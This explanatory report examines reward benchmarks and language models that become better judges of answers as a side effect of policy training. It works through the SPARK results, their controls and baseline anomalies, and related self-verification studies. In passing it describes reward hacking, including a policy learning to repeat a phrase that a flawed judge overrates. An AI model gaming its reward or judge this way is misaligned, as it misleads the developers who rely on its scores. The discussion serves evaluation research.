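# What Reward Benchmark Gains Reveal About Evaluators Trained as Side Effects

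## What do reward benchmarks measure, and what is a side-effect evaluator?

A reward benchmark tests how well an AI model judges answers. Each prompt comes with at least one good answer and at least one worse one, and the benchmark measures how often the model picks a good one. Language models now do much of the grading when developers train other language models, so developers use these benchmarks to find out beforehand which graders to trust.

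Most models on reward benchmarks were trained to grade answers, but some were not, or were trained to do so only as a secondary aim. Their developers wanted a model that answers questions better, noticed that it had also gained several points on a reward benchmark, and reported the gain as a second benefit. How much of a benefit it is depends on the details of the training and the tests.

### Policies, rewards and judges

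A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model answers prompts, each answer receives a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy, and each answer sampled from it during training a rollout.

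For some tasks, a simple program can supply the reward. It compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) credit RLVR with substantial gains in mathematics and code, but note that no such program exists for creative writing, open-ended questions, or long tasks with several acceptable outcomes.

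In those areas developers turn to a judge, meaning any model, or any mode of a model, that scores or ranks answers. A reward model is a judge whose training prepares it to steer a policy with its scores. The classic version reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. Its developers fit it to pairs of answers in which a person or another model has preferred one, using the Bradley–Terry model of preference:

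P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The odds depend only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is better, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance.

A generative reward model is instead a language model that reads the prompt and the candidate answers and writes an assessment, usually with reasons. A program then extracts a score or a preference from that text. Any chat model can do this, well or badly, if given a suitable prompt, which is why researchers can test a policy on a reward benchmark.

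Developers use judges in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N answers from a model and keep the one the judge scores highest, without further training. In reinforcement learning (RL), they use the judge's score as the reward for training the policy. The downstream RL outcome is the quality of the trained policy, as measured by an independent test. It can be poor even when rewards are high, because the policy may gain reward from the judge without the improvement that the reward was meant to track. This is called reward hacking.

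One training algorithm recurs throughout the research on these judges: Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples several answers to the same prompt and grades them on a curve. If answer i receives reward r_i, its "advantage" is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

and the update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. Take four answers to an arithmetic problem, of which only one is right, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If three of the four had been right, each right answer would get only +0.58 and the lone mistake −1.73. If all four had been right, every difference from the mean would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

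An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), compares each answer's reward with an estimate instead of with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. The estimate comes from a value function, a second network that learns to predict how much reward the policy will earn. Yang and colleagues note that this network, which GRPO does not need, is often about as large as the policy.

### How the benchmarks work

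The first widely used test of this kind was *RewardBench* (2024). Each item is a prompt with one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer. The judge scores both and is correct if the chosen answer scores higher, so guessing yields 50%. The overall score averages four sections (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning) and a fifth, made of older test sets, at half weight. This average can hide large differences between sections. One 7-billion-parameter reward model in the published results scores 76.9 overall, but 97.8 on ordinary chat and 50.7 on hard chat, which is about chance.

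*REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor. In five of its six domains, each prompt comes with one good answer and three bad ones, and the judge has to rank the good one first, so guessing now yields 25%. The extra wrong answers alone lower scores considerably. A judge that wins 80% of its pairwise comparisons would win three in a row only 51% of the time if the comparisons were independent. They are not quite independent, since all three involve the same good answer, so the real drop is smaller. Leading models score 20 points or more below their results on the original test.

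The benchmark has 1,865 prompts. About 70% come from real conversations between people and chatbots and had not appeared in earlier test sets, which lowers the risk that a judge was trained on them.

| Domain | Prompts | How the makers settled which answer is good | Weight of one prompt in the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree | 0.035 points |
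| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checked the constraint, e.g. "Answer without the letter u" | 0.10 points |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among sampled answers, then a check by hand | 0.09 points |
| Safety | 450 | Written rubrics, then a check by hand | 0.037 points |
| Focus | 495 | Bad answers respond to a subtly altered prompt | 0.034 points |
| Ties | 102 | Written and checked by hand | Separate scoring rule |

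The last column follows from the scoring method, which takes a plain average of the six domain scores regardless of how many prompts each domain has. A prompt about precise instructions therefore counts three times as much as one about focus. Scores in the small domains are also noisy. Each mathematics item is worth more than half a point of the mathematics score, and for a judge that gets about half of the 183 items right, the standard error is close to four points. A rise of two or three points in the mathematics score, from one run of one model, is weak evidence of improvement.

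The Ties domain instead contains questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A judge earns credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and more credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A judge that scores green much higher than red loses credit.

Most policies that double as judges are generative, so how a generative judge is tested matters for the rest of this report. Malik and colleagues tried two methods. In one, they showed the model all four answers and asked for the best. In the other, they asked it to rate each answer separately from 1 to 10. Under the ratings method, a good answer that ties for first place with one other earns half a point, and a four-way tie earns a quarter, the same as guessing. Ties were common because generative judges tend to give several answers the same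 rating. The published score for each model is the better of its two results. A purpose-built reward model with 8 billion parameters led their table at 84.1, ahead of Google's much larger general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5.

The usual test for models that handle images as well as text is *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024), which contains 1,250 pairs of answers to questions about pictures. Of these, 749 concern hallucination (claims about things that the picture does not show), 318 concern reasoning, and 183 are general requests. The judge sees each pair five times, with the order of the two answers shuffled, and the majority verdict counts. A judge that picks the right answer three times out of five therefore gets the same credit as one that picks it every time. Voting can also make a judge less accurate on pairs it usually gets wrong. If it has a 40% chance of being right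 about a pair on any one viewing, its chance of being right after five votes falls to 32%. *VL-RewardBench* reports something like this for two open models of 72 billion parameters, which lost 1.7 and 2.6 points as the number of votes went from one to five. It gives both the overall accuracy, in which hallucination makes up 60% of the total, and an average of the three category scores.

Most of the open models in the 2024 results score below 50%, which is chance on a two-way choice, because of how Li and colleagues selected the items. For the hallucination and general categories, they ran four small models over a large pool of pairs and kept only those that all four misjudged. Human reviewers then cut these 3,785 pairs to 932. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four filtering models, scored 19.1% on the hallucination pairs and 51.1% on the reasoning pairs, which did not go through this filter.

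This makes gains on VL-RewardBench hard to interpret. A judge that always chose the first answer would score about 50%, because the order is random, and would beat most of the small models in the table. A small model can therefore gain many points by losing a bad habit, without becoming better at judging answers. Li and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a critic and found that it scored 52.9%, 14.7 points above its untrained version. The rise may well reflect real improvement, since the benchmark was built from the pairs that are hardest for small models. But on such pairs, a judge that had become erratic would score much like one that had improved. Scores on ordinary pairs, where Google's Gemini models exceeded 95%, would distinguish the two.

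A generative judge may also ramble, refuse, or fail to name a winner, leaving no readable verdict. Li and colleagues give no general rule for these cases, although their critic comparison includes only items from which they could extract a score. Anyone who counts unreadable verdicts as errors will mistake improvements in a model's formatting for better judgement.

### Where side-effect evaluators come from

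A side-effect evaluator is a judge that comes out of training whose main aim was a better policy. The critic that Li and colleagues tested does not qualify, because its developers trained it to judge. There are at least five routes by which policy training can yield one:

- The policy gets no practice in judging at all. It trains only on answering, and afterwards a researcher prompts it to compare or mark answers.
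- The policy practises on its own graded answers. RLVR leaves behind a stock of rollouts with marks attached, which developers normally throw away; Liu, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *SPARK*, turn them into exercises such as deciding whether an answer is correct or which of two is better.
- Developers mix judging tasks, for instance pairs with known human preferences, into the same training run as the answering tasks. A method called URPO, short for Unified Reward and Policy Optimization, takes this approach.
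- A researcher reads scores from the policy's probabilities. If training has made an answer more likely than it was before, that rise can serve as a score, and no written verdict is needed.
- Developers keep the value function from PPO, which they would otherwise discard, and use its forecasts of reward to rank answers.

The term "side effect" applies only loosely to the second and third routes, because the model does train on judging. It still fits as long as the judging exercises serve the policy and the reward benchmark is an extra result. Whether the model trained on judging matters when comparing gains. Improvement in a policy that has never seen a judging prompt is more surprising, and is better evidence of how answering relates to judging, than improvement in one that has practised on thousands of them. Nearly all the published evidence, on any route, comes from open models with 1.5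 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

### Two readings of a gain

Suppose a policy scores ten points higher on a reward benchmark after training. It may have become a better judge in general, detecting errors it used to miss, including in other subjects and formats. It may also have adapted to the test, by giving its verdicts in a form the scoring program can read, assuming that each set contains exactly one good answer, or relying on surface features that go with good answers in this benchmark. Both could contribute to the gain, in unknown proportions.

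The difference hardly matters for some purposes, such as sorting answers that resemble the benchmark's, where a developer can use the score as it stands. It matters a great deal for an overseer, meaning a judge whose verdicts people rely on for new kinds of output, including outputs optimised to score well with it. An overseer has to do several things that a benchmark doesn't test.

A side-effect evaluator has to judge domains outside its training. RLVR trains a policy on problems with checkable answers, and a judge that develops from this training got its feedback on those problems. Since a program can already check them, people need judges for other work, such as essays, advice, plans and long agent tasks. A benchmark with three or six domains covers only a small part of that work.

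A judge used in reinforcement learning also has to score outputs optimised against it. Training blindly searches for answers that this particular judge overrates, whereas the answers in a reward benchmark were fixed in advance, without any such search. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain the difficulty in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* by counting possible texts. A vocabulary of V word-pieces allows V^H texts of length H, which is about 10^470 for a vocabulary of 50,000 and a text of 100 pieces. A reward model learns from a minute sample of these. As training changes the policy, the policy's answers drift away from that sample, and the reward model has to extrapolate.

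A rare flaw can matter little on a benchmark but a lot in training. Suppose a judge gives top marks to any answer containing some odd phrase, and one answer in a thousand contains it. In RewardBench 2, this would affect perhaps seven answers and lower the judge's score by less than half a point. Under GRPO, the first rollout to include the phrase would receive a large positive advantage, the policy would become slightly more likely to use it again, and after enough updates the phrase might appear in most answers. Liu and colleagues argue that a judge sharing the policy's weights is better suited to this situation because it changes along with the policy, while a separate reward model lags behind. That would help it keep up with new kinds of answers, but it wouldn't ensure that it judges them correctly.

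Finally, an overseer used in training has to rank close candidates from one policy. Benchmark makers generally want a clear difference between good and bad answers, so that the labels are hard to dispute. In the Focus domain of RewardBench 2, for example, the bad answers respond to a slightly different question. Rollouts from a single policy are often equally fluent and on topic, and differ only in one step of an argument. If the judge rates them all 7 out of 10, the GRPO advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing. If it rates them 7.1, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.0, dividing by the standard deviation turns that tenth of a point into advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, the same as for one right answer and three wrong ones. GRPO treats a real difference and noise in the scores the same way, so the judge's accuracy on fine differences directly affects what the policy learns.

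## What does a model learn about judging from its own graded answers?

SPARK, which Liu and colleagues published in September 2025, trains a model to judge the graded rollouts that ordinary RLVR discards. They report an average gain of 12.1 points on reward benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model, without human preference data or a separate reward model. They also published several control runs that make it possible to work out where the gain came from.

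The three SPARK models all started from open models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. SPARK-VL-7B and SPARK-VL-32B take images as well as text, and were trained on about 19,000 and 24,000 questions with known answers, respectively. SPARK-7B takes only text and was trained on about 25,000.

### One problem through the training loop

In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to find the perimeter of a letter T made of two rectangles, each 2 by 4 inches. The answer is 20 inches, because the two perimeters add up to 24 and the 2-inch edge where the rectangles meet is subtracted twice. The published example comes from the finished model, so the four answers below only illustrate what might happen during training.

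The model writes several solutions to the problem, each with reasoning and a boxed final answer. Say the boxed answers are 20, 20, 16 and 14. A program compares each with the stored answer and returns rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, ignoring the reasoning. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the update makes the two right solutions more likely. The training objective also penalizes KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference copy.

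All of this is ordinary RLVR. SPARK then builds three kinds of exercise from the marked answers:

- **Pointwise:** the model sees the problem with one answer, such as 16, and has to decide whether it is correct.
- **Pairwise:** the model sees two answers, such as 20 and 16, and has to choose the correct one.
- **Reflection:** the model sees one answer, judges it, and works out a correct solution if the answer is wrong.

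The marks already determine the right response to each exercise, so nobody has to label the exercises. When the model stops making one mistake and starts making another, the new mistake appears in later exercises.

An exercise can show the model only the final answer or the reasoning as well. If the model sees only "16 inches", it has to solve the problem itself and compare answers. With the full reasoning, it can look for a faulty step, which is closer to what a judge of essays or plans has to do. But the mark depends only on the final answer, even when the model is shown the reasoning and prompted to judge whether both are correct.

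A solution can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, as the published T example shows. On its first attempt, the model adds up the sides to 14 but puts 16 in the box. It judges this answer wrong, tries again and gets 20, the correct answer. But its new explanation has the rectangles overlapping along their 4-inch sides, which would make a square with a perimeter of 16 inches. During training, this solution would earn the full reward, and a judging exercise built from it would carry the label "correct". A later method, *StructReward* (2026), avoids this problem by altering exactly one step of a solution, so that the location of the error is known. *StructReward* uses recycled rollouts to improve the policy and does not train a separate judge, so it is a follow-up to SPARK and not a replication.

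Liu and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which more accurate judging leads to better policy updates, which lead to better rollouts, which further improve the judging. But the algorithm has no mechanism for the first step, in which accurate judging improves the policy updates, because the reward for answering always comes from the rule that checks the final answer. For a given set of rollouts, that reward would be the same if the model's verdicts were random. Judging practice may still help the model answer, since both skills depend on the same weights.

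The paper therefore never tests the judge as a source of reward, either for SPARK's own policy or for another. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and replaces the separate reward model in training with the policy's own evaluations. It also reports a better judge "as a byproduct of training", which scores 85.15 on the original RewardBench, against 83.55 for the reward model it replaced.

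### Where the 12.1 points come from

The average for SPARK-VL-7B combines four columns of results. Two cover whole benchmarks and the other two cover only the maths questions from those benchmarks, so the maths questions count twice. One control run trained the same starting model with GRPO on answering questions, without any judging exercises.

| Test | Original model | Answering practice only | Full SPARK | SPARK's gain |
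|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 45.8 | 46.1 | 49.3 | +3.5 |
| RewardBench 2, maths only | 38.8 | 40.4 | 39.2 | +0.4 |
| VL-RewardBench | 47.7 | 51.5 | 62.7 | +15.0 |
| VL-RewardBench, maths only | 35.5 | 62.1 | 65.1 | +29.6 |
| Average of the four | 42.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 | +12.1 |

The maths questions in VL-RewardBench account for 61% of the total gain, and the two VL-RewardBench columns together for 92%. The gain on RewardBench 2 is modest overall and negligible in maths, the only subject in which the model had practised judging.

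The share of SPARK's gain that comes from the judging exercises depends on which columns are averaged. In the four-column average, answering practice alone yields about 8 of the 12 points. In the average of the two whole benchmarks, it yields 2.05 of the 9.25 points. The published average therefore overstates how much the judge improved and obscures most of what the recycled answers contributed.

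Nearly all of that contribution is on VL-RewardBench, where full SPARK beats answering practice by 11.2 points. In another control run, Liu and colleagues trained the model on both answering and judging with plain GRPO, and it scored 54.4 there, 8.3 points below SPARK. SPARK adds reflection exercises and builds its exercises from the model's current answers. One or both of these differences may explain the gap, but the paper has no run that separates them. On the RewardBench 2 maths questions, SPARK scores lower than this control, 39.2 against 43.7.

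### A baseline below chance

The largest gain was on the maths questions in VL-RewardBench, where the original model scored 35.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Bad luck is not a plausible explanation. Liu and colleagues do not give the number of maths pairs, but even with only 150, a guessing judge would score between 42% and 58% about 95% of the time.

A habit of always choosing the first answer would also give about 50%, and the filter behind the low scores elsewhere in the benchmark did not apply to the reasoning pairs. That leaves two explanations:

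- The model often failed to give a readable verdict, and the scoring program counted this as an error. If it guessed whenever it did give a verdict, 29% of verdicts would have to be missing to produce a score of 35.5%.
- The model consistently preferred wrong answers. This could happen if it solved each problem itself, made the same mistake as the wrong answer, and chose the answer that agreed with it.

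The other models in the table count against the second explanation, that a model which gets better at maths also becomes a better judge of maths. If that were right, the jump from 35.5 to 62.1 after answering practice would be a real improvement. VL-ReThinker-7B, a reasoning model from the group that assembled SPARK's image questions, averages 55.6 on seven maths tests, almost the same as the 55.2 of the model that practised only answering. Yet it scores 32.5 on the VL-RewardBench maths questions, while the model that practised only answering scores 62.1. Better maths is therefore very unlikely to explain why one model rose 27 points and the other did not rise at all.

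The 32-billion-parameter version of VL-ReThinker is a more extreme case. It is better at maths than the original Qwen model of its size (62.9 against 57.2), but it scores 23.5% at choosing between two maths answers, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Missing verdicts are a simpler explanation than a tendency to pick the wrong answer, though about half would have to be missing.

An independent test of the same starting model also points to a problem with the baseline. *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets 54.6% of VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs right and 31.9% of the whole benchmark. Liu and colleagues report 47.7% for the whole benchmark. The 15.8-point difference between the two overall scores is larger than SPARK's entire gain on the benchmark.

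The reasoning category also includes questions from subjects other than maths, so 54.6% and 35.5% do not strictly contradict each other. But if maths made up half of the category, the model would have to score about 74% on the other half, which is higher than the best reasoning score Li and colleagues recorded for any model (70.5%, by GPT-4o).

Missing verdicts therefore probably account for much of the 29.6-point gain. Counts of unreadable verdicts before and after training would show how much, but Liu and colleagues do not report them. The final score of 65.1 is still well above chance. If the original model's true accuracy on these pairs was near the 54.6% that Chen and colleagues measured for reasoning, SPARK improved it by about ten points.

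### The text model and the larger model

SPARK-7B gives cleaner evidence. Guessing on most of RewardBench 2 yields 25%, and the original text model scores 49.5, so the baseline has no obvious defect. Liu and colleagues ran three controls:

| Training of the 7B text model | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench 2, maths only | Average on six tests of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 |
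| Answering only | 48.4 | 40.4 | 51.8 |
| Judging only | 43.6 | 40.4 | 51.6 |
| Answering and judging | 48.3 | 43.7 | 53.2 |
| Full SPARK | 58.8 | 55.7 | 56.6 |

Practice at answering alone did not improve the model's judging, and the average of its two reward scores fell slightly, from 45.3 to 44.4. Practice at judging alone lowered the average to 42.0, which the authors attribute to overfitting. Combining the two raised it from the original 45.3 to 46.0. The full method raised it to 57.3, 12 points above the original model and 11 above the best control.

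This is the strongest result in the paper, and practice at judging alone does not explain it, because the model that only practised judging became worse at it. Compared with the combined run, SPARK adds reflection and exercises drawn from current answers. Reflection may matter because its exercises are harder to get right by guessing. A model that guesses will get half of the yes-or-no exercises right, but it is unlikely to guess a perimeter of 20 inches. This explanation remains speculative without a run that omits only the reflection exercises.

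Formatting could still explain part of the gain. If the benchmark asked for a rating of each answer, a judge that gave many tied ratings would score higher just by spreading its ratings out. Liu and colleagues used the benchmark's official prompts but do not report how often ratings tied.

The gains are much smaller at 32 billion parameters. SPARK-VL-32B scores 3.3 points higher than its starting model on RewardBench 2 and 2.2 higher on VL-RewardBench. On those benchmarks' maths questions, it gains 3.1 and 3.6 points respectively, for an overall average gain of 3.0. It is mildly encouraging that all four scores rose, but each gain is small for a single training run, and there is no run with answering practice alone for comparison. Combining answering and judging practice without SPARK's additions lowered the average score from 58.0 to 55.9.

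The original 32B model scores 56.0 on the VL-RewardBench maths questions, which is above chance. The gain at this size is 3.6 points, compared with 29.6 for the smaller model. A better judge has less room to improve, so some of this difference is natural. The gain would also be smaller if most of the smaller model's improvement came from repairing a fault that the larger model did not have.

The tables also include reasoning models from other groups, which were trained without the SPARK exercises. Of the ten with a RewardBench 2 score, nine score lower than the original Qwen model of the same size. Two text models, Simple-RL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, score about 31, against 49.5 for the original. Their developers trained both from base models that had never learned to follow instructions, so the low scores may reflect trouble following the judging prompt more than poor judging. Even so,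 these results give little reason to expect that reasoning training alone produces a better judge.

### From maths to other subjects

All of SPARK's judging exercises came from maths, according to Liu and colleagues, while the two reward benchmarks cover many subjects. The researchers conclude that the model's judgement generalised beyond maths. They give no scores for the other subjects, but we can estimate those from the scores they do give.

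If Liu and colleagues computed the overall RewardBench 2 score in the usual way, as a plain average of the six domains, the five non-maths domains gained an average of 4.1 points in SPARK-VL-7B, 8.2 in SPARK-7B and 3.3 in SPARK-VL-32B. These averages could hide a large gain in one domain and losses in others, but they do show that maths questions did not produce the overall gains.

The calculation for VL-RewardBench assumes that the overall score is plain accuracy, and it depends on how many pairs count as maths. If all 318 reasoning pairs do, the original 7B model got 52% of the remaining pairs right, answering practice lowered this to 48%, and SPARK raised it to 62%. If only 150 pairs count as maths, the figures are 49%, 50% and 62%. Either way, answering practice left the model close to chance outside maths, and SPARK took it about twelve points above chance. This supports the paper's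 claim better than the averages it cites.

What the model learned is less clear. One published example asks for a description of a landmark in a picture of a mountain lake. One answer praises the clear blue sky and gives the landmark's name as "sa_1563", which looks like a file name. The other describes the lake and states that the place cannot be identified. SPARK-VL-7B prefers the second and points out that the picture shows no sky. In another example, it prefers the description of a street scene that leaves out a fire hydrant and a trash bag, because neither is clearly visible.

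Both verdicts are sensible, but a judge could reach them by favouring the answer that claims less, without looking closely at the picture. Such a rule might work well on this benchmark. Li and colleagues tagged the errors in 895 pairs, and in 59% of them the error concerned whether some object was present. They found that good answers did not tend to be shorter than bad ones, so a preference for brevity would not be enough, but a preference for fewer doubtful objects might be. The original model's verdicts on these pairs aren't reported, so we can't tell whether training changed them.

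The judge could at least handle a new format. In training, it marked short answers or maths solutions and put its verdict in a box. On VL-RewardBench, it has to compare two descriptions for accuracy, completeness, clarity and relevance, then name the better answer in a sentence. In the published examples it does this criterion by criterion, which it could not have done if it had learned only the format of its training exercises.

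Liu and colleagues trained versions of SPARK-VL-7B on exercises that showed only final answers, only full reasoning, or a mix of both. On RewardBench 2, the answer-only version scored 47.2, the reasoning-only version 52.5 and the mixed version 49.3. The reasoning-only version also had a higher average over all four reward columns (54.9) than the published model (54.1), which Liu and colleagues preferred because it is better at maths. Practice at judging full reasoning may transfer to other subjects better than practice at checking final answers, although these are differences of a few points between single runs.

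### Judging and correcting its own answers

Liu and colleagues also had SPARK-VL-7B and the original model solve problems from seven maths tests and then judge whether their own answers were right. SPARK-VL-7B did better on precision (the share of accepted answers that were right), recall (the share of right answers that it accepted) and F1, which combines the two. The improvement was especially large on MMK12, MathVerse and WeMath.

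However, each model judged its own answers, and more of SPARK's were correct: on MMK12, the original model solves 45.1% of the problems and SPARK solves 71.8%. A judge that approved every answer would have perfect recall and a precision equal to the share of correct answers, so its F1 would rise from 0.62 to 0.84 with no change in its judgement. The MathVerse result is more convincing, because SPARK solves only 3.8 percentage points more of the problems than the original model and its self-judgement still improved markedly. A fairer comparison would have both models judge the same answers.

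A judge that can recognise its own mistakes should be useful for correcting them. This was tested with a loop in which the model answers, judges its answer, and tries again until it accepts one. The loop lowered the original model's average over the seven maths tests from 49.1 to 39.9, and its WeMath score from 62.1 to 24.1, presumably because the model rejected right answers and replaced them with wrong ones. For the model that had practised only answering, the average rose from 55.2 to 56.6.

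For SPARK-VL-7B, the authors report only one score, 58.8, and describe its gain from the loop as substantially larger. But 58.8 is also the model's score in the main results, and the authors do not give separate scores with and without the loop. If 58.8 includes the loop, it should be compared with the answering-only model's 56.6, which leaves an advantage of 2.2 points. If it excludes the loop, the paper does not report the loop's effect on SPARK-VL-7B. The clearest finding therefore comes from the original model, which shows that a weak judge can do a lot of damage when a system acts on its verdicts.

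### The same idea in code generation

*Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (Batjargal and Tomuro, 2026) tried SPARK's approach on programming problems. It used the 3-billion-parameter coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights, leaving the original weights fixed. The model trained on 311 short Python problems, and its reward was the share of unit tests its program passed, minus a penalty for crashes and similar failures. One run used GRPO alone, while the other used a single adapter for both GRPO and training on recycled programs.

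Their recycling differs a lot from SPARK's. They turned off pointwise judging because its one-word answers look so unlike programs, and they gave pairwise comparison one-twentieth the weight of reflection. In reflection, the model received a failing program with its error message and learned to reproduce a correct one, taken from its own passing attempts or, if it had none, from the reference solutions supplied with the problems.

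The recycling run drifted much further from the original model than GRPO alone did, even though it had the stronger penalty on drift. After five rounds, its KL divergence was 0.0822, about 34 times the 0.0024 of GRPO alone. The average length of its solutions also fell from 185 tokens in the first round to 95 in the fifth, while solutions from the GRPO-only run stayed near 180.

The recycling run's pass rate on the training problems rose from 59% to 66% over five rounds, and to 70% after a sixth. GRPO alone had reached 67% by the fifth round, so the recycling doesn't explain the rise. On HumanEval, a separate set of 164 programming problems, the original model solves 79.6% on a single attempt. GRPO alone peaked at 81.6% in the fourth round and returned to 79.6% after the fifth, by which point the recycling run had dropped to 77.1%.

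The gap on HumanEval is about four problems, from one run with one random seed, and Batjargal and Tomuro are right not to make much of it. The drift is too large and steady to dismiss, but its cause is uncertain. The recycling run received more updates than the other run, and they did not test the two with equal numbers of updates. The reference solutions may also have pulled the model towards someone else's programming style, which would not happen in a method that uses only the model's own answers. An earlier, shorter run with recycling drifted far less (0.0136) and scored 80.0% on HumanEval, so the amount of training and the weight on the exercises seem to matter.

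The study does give a reason for caution about training one set of weights to do both jobs. Extra exercises can change a policy substantially without improving its answers to new problems, and a rising pass rate in training will not reveal this. The study provides much less evidence on whether SPARK produces good judges, because the model had almost no practice in judging and Batjargal and Tomuro did not test it on a reward benchmark. They measured how often it could repair its own failing programs. It succeeded in 4 of 34 attempts before training and 3 of 36 at the end, too few to establish a change.

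No independent rerun of SPARK's reward-benchmark tests appears to have been published. Liu and colleagues have released the weights, training data and code for SPARK-VL-7B, so other researchers could measure the model's accuracy in each domain and count how many unreadable verdicts it and the original model produce.

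## Does training a model to answer make it a better judge?

SPARK's text model became slightly worse at judging after practice at answering alone. This is unexpected, since students who learn to solve equations usually get better at marking them too. The result comes from one control run in a study about something else, but other researchers have since directly compared practice at answering with practice at judging.

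### Answering practice against judging practice

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of each of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on the same maths problems. One copy was rewarded only for right answers, and the other only for correctly saying whether one of its own answers was right. Both copies trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps with the same batch size.

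As in SPARK, the judging exercises came from the model's current attempts. Most attempts are wrong early in training and right later, so a judge could earn high reward by always giving the same verdict. Chen and colleagues therefore put equal numbers of right and wrong answers in every batch, so that a constant verdict would be correct only 50% of the time. They also dropped malformed answers, overlong answers, and problems the model never solved, and drew each batch from many different problems.

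In the test, every model judged the same solutions, written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. This avoids the flaw in SPARK's self-judging test.

| Model size | Judging accuracy before training | After answering practice | After judging practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 (+0.4) | 62.3 (+16.7) |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 (−4.6) | 65.7 (+5.9) |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 (+4.4) | 69.5 (+5.0) |

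Averaged over the three model sizes, training on judging added 9.2 points and training on answering added nothing. Chen and colleagues conclude that getting better at answering does not make a model a better judge, even on the same task.

The 7-billion-parameter model doesn't fit that conclusion well. Answering practice improved it 87% as much as judging practice did, and the 0.7-point gap is too small to mean much. With three sizes and one run of each, we can't tell whether the asymmetry fades as models grow or this result is due to chance.

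Another possibility is that answering practice helps judging only when it improves the answers. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered by majority vote on four maths tests, its average rose only from 23.1 to 23.4, although voting can hide improvement in single attempts. The trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 16.3% of the 2024 problems from AIME, a hard American competition, whereas Lu and colleagues measured 6.3% for the same model before training. On the easier MATH-500 test, it scored slightly below their figure for the untrained model. The two groups may have used different prompts and settings, so the comparison is rough. If it holds, the smallest model had learned little that could have carried over to judging.

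Some of the 16.7-point gain may come from better formatting, because the smallest model started below 50% and judging practice rewards a readable verdict as well as a correct one. We also don't know what a judge that approved everything would have scored, because the results table omits the share of DeepSeek's solutions that were right.

A more practical test suggests that much of the gain is real. Chen and colleagues had the smallest models answer each problem many times, judge their own answers, and combine those verdicts with a majority vote. For the model trained to judge, adding the verdicts raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.4 points on three of four tests and made no difference on the fourth. The 3.4-point gain represents one problem on a 30-problem test. For the model trained to answer, adding the verdicts changed accuracy by −2.2 to +0.2 points.

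### Why judging practice improves answers

The copies trained to judge also became good at answering, though they were never rewarded for a right answer. From the smallest model to the largest, they averaged 21.7, 29.5 and 38.4 on six maths tests, compared with 20.2, 28.5 and 38.9 for the copies trained to answer. The judging copies also wrote much less. The largest used about 1,150 tokens per problem, compared with nearly 4,460 for the largest copy trained to answer.

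This is less surprising given what the exercises required. In the paper's notation, the judge receives the problem and an answer but not the reasoning behind it, so it usually has to solve the problem itself, as in SPARK's answer-only exercises. Rewarding correct verdicts therefore indirectly rewards correct solutions, and the model practices answering while it learns to judge.

The reverse is much less true, which may explain the asymmetry. A model can find the right answer without evaluating a wrong one. Reasoning models write phrases that look like checks on their own work, and RLVR could in principle reinforce the useful ones. But Chen and colleagues cite research that found most of these checks have little effect on the final answer.

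Their explanation is that practice in judging teaches a model to detect when a solution is going wrong. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked each model to continue. The model trained to judge recovered significantly more often than the untrained one, while training to answer helped only marginally. This result is compatible with the idea that judging also involves hidden practice in answering, and both may contribute. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) also reports that training a model to judge improved its general abilities.

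### Evidence from other models

The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Meituan, describes a similar asymmetry in a much larger model, which has 560 billion parameters and uses about 27 billion for each token. The report observes that even advanced reasoning models often struggle to tell whether their own solutions are correct. When the model stops getting better at answering, Meituan's engineers switch to having it practice judging for a while, and they report that this speeds up training.

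The report gives no figures for either observation, and it is not independent confirmation, because several of Chen's co-authors work at Meituan. Its claim is also different, since a model that answers well may judge poorly and still judge better than it did before it learned to answer.

Wu and Raghunathan's *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison. They trained Qwen3-8B on hard maths problems with RLVR until its answers stopped improving. The trained model then worked in a loop where a judge accepted or rejected each solution and explained what was wrong, and the model tried again. The judge was either the original Qwen3-8B or a copy of the trained model, while the answering model stayed the same. The trained copy was only slightly more useful as a judge.

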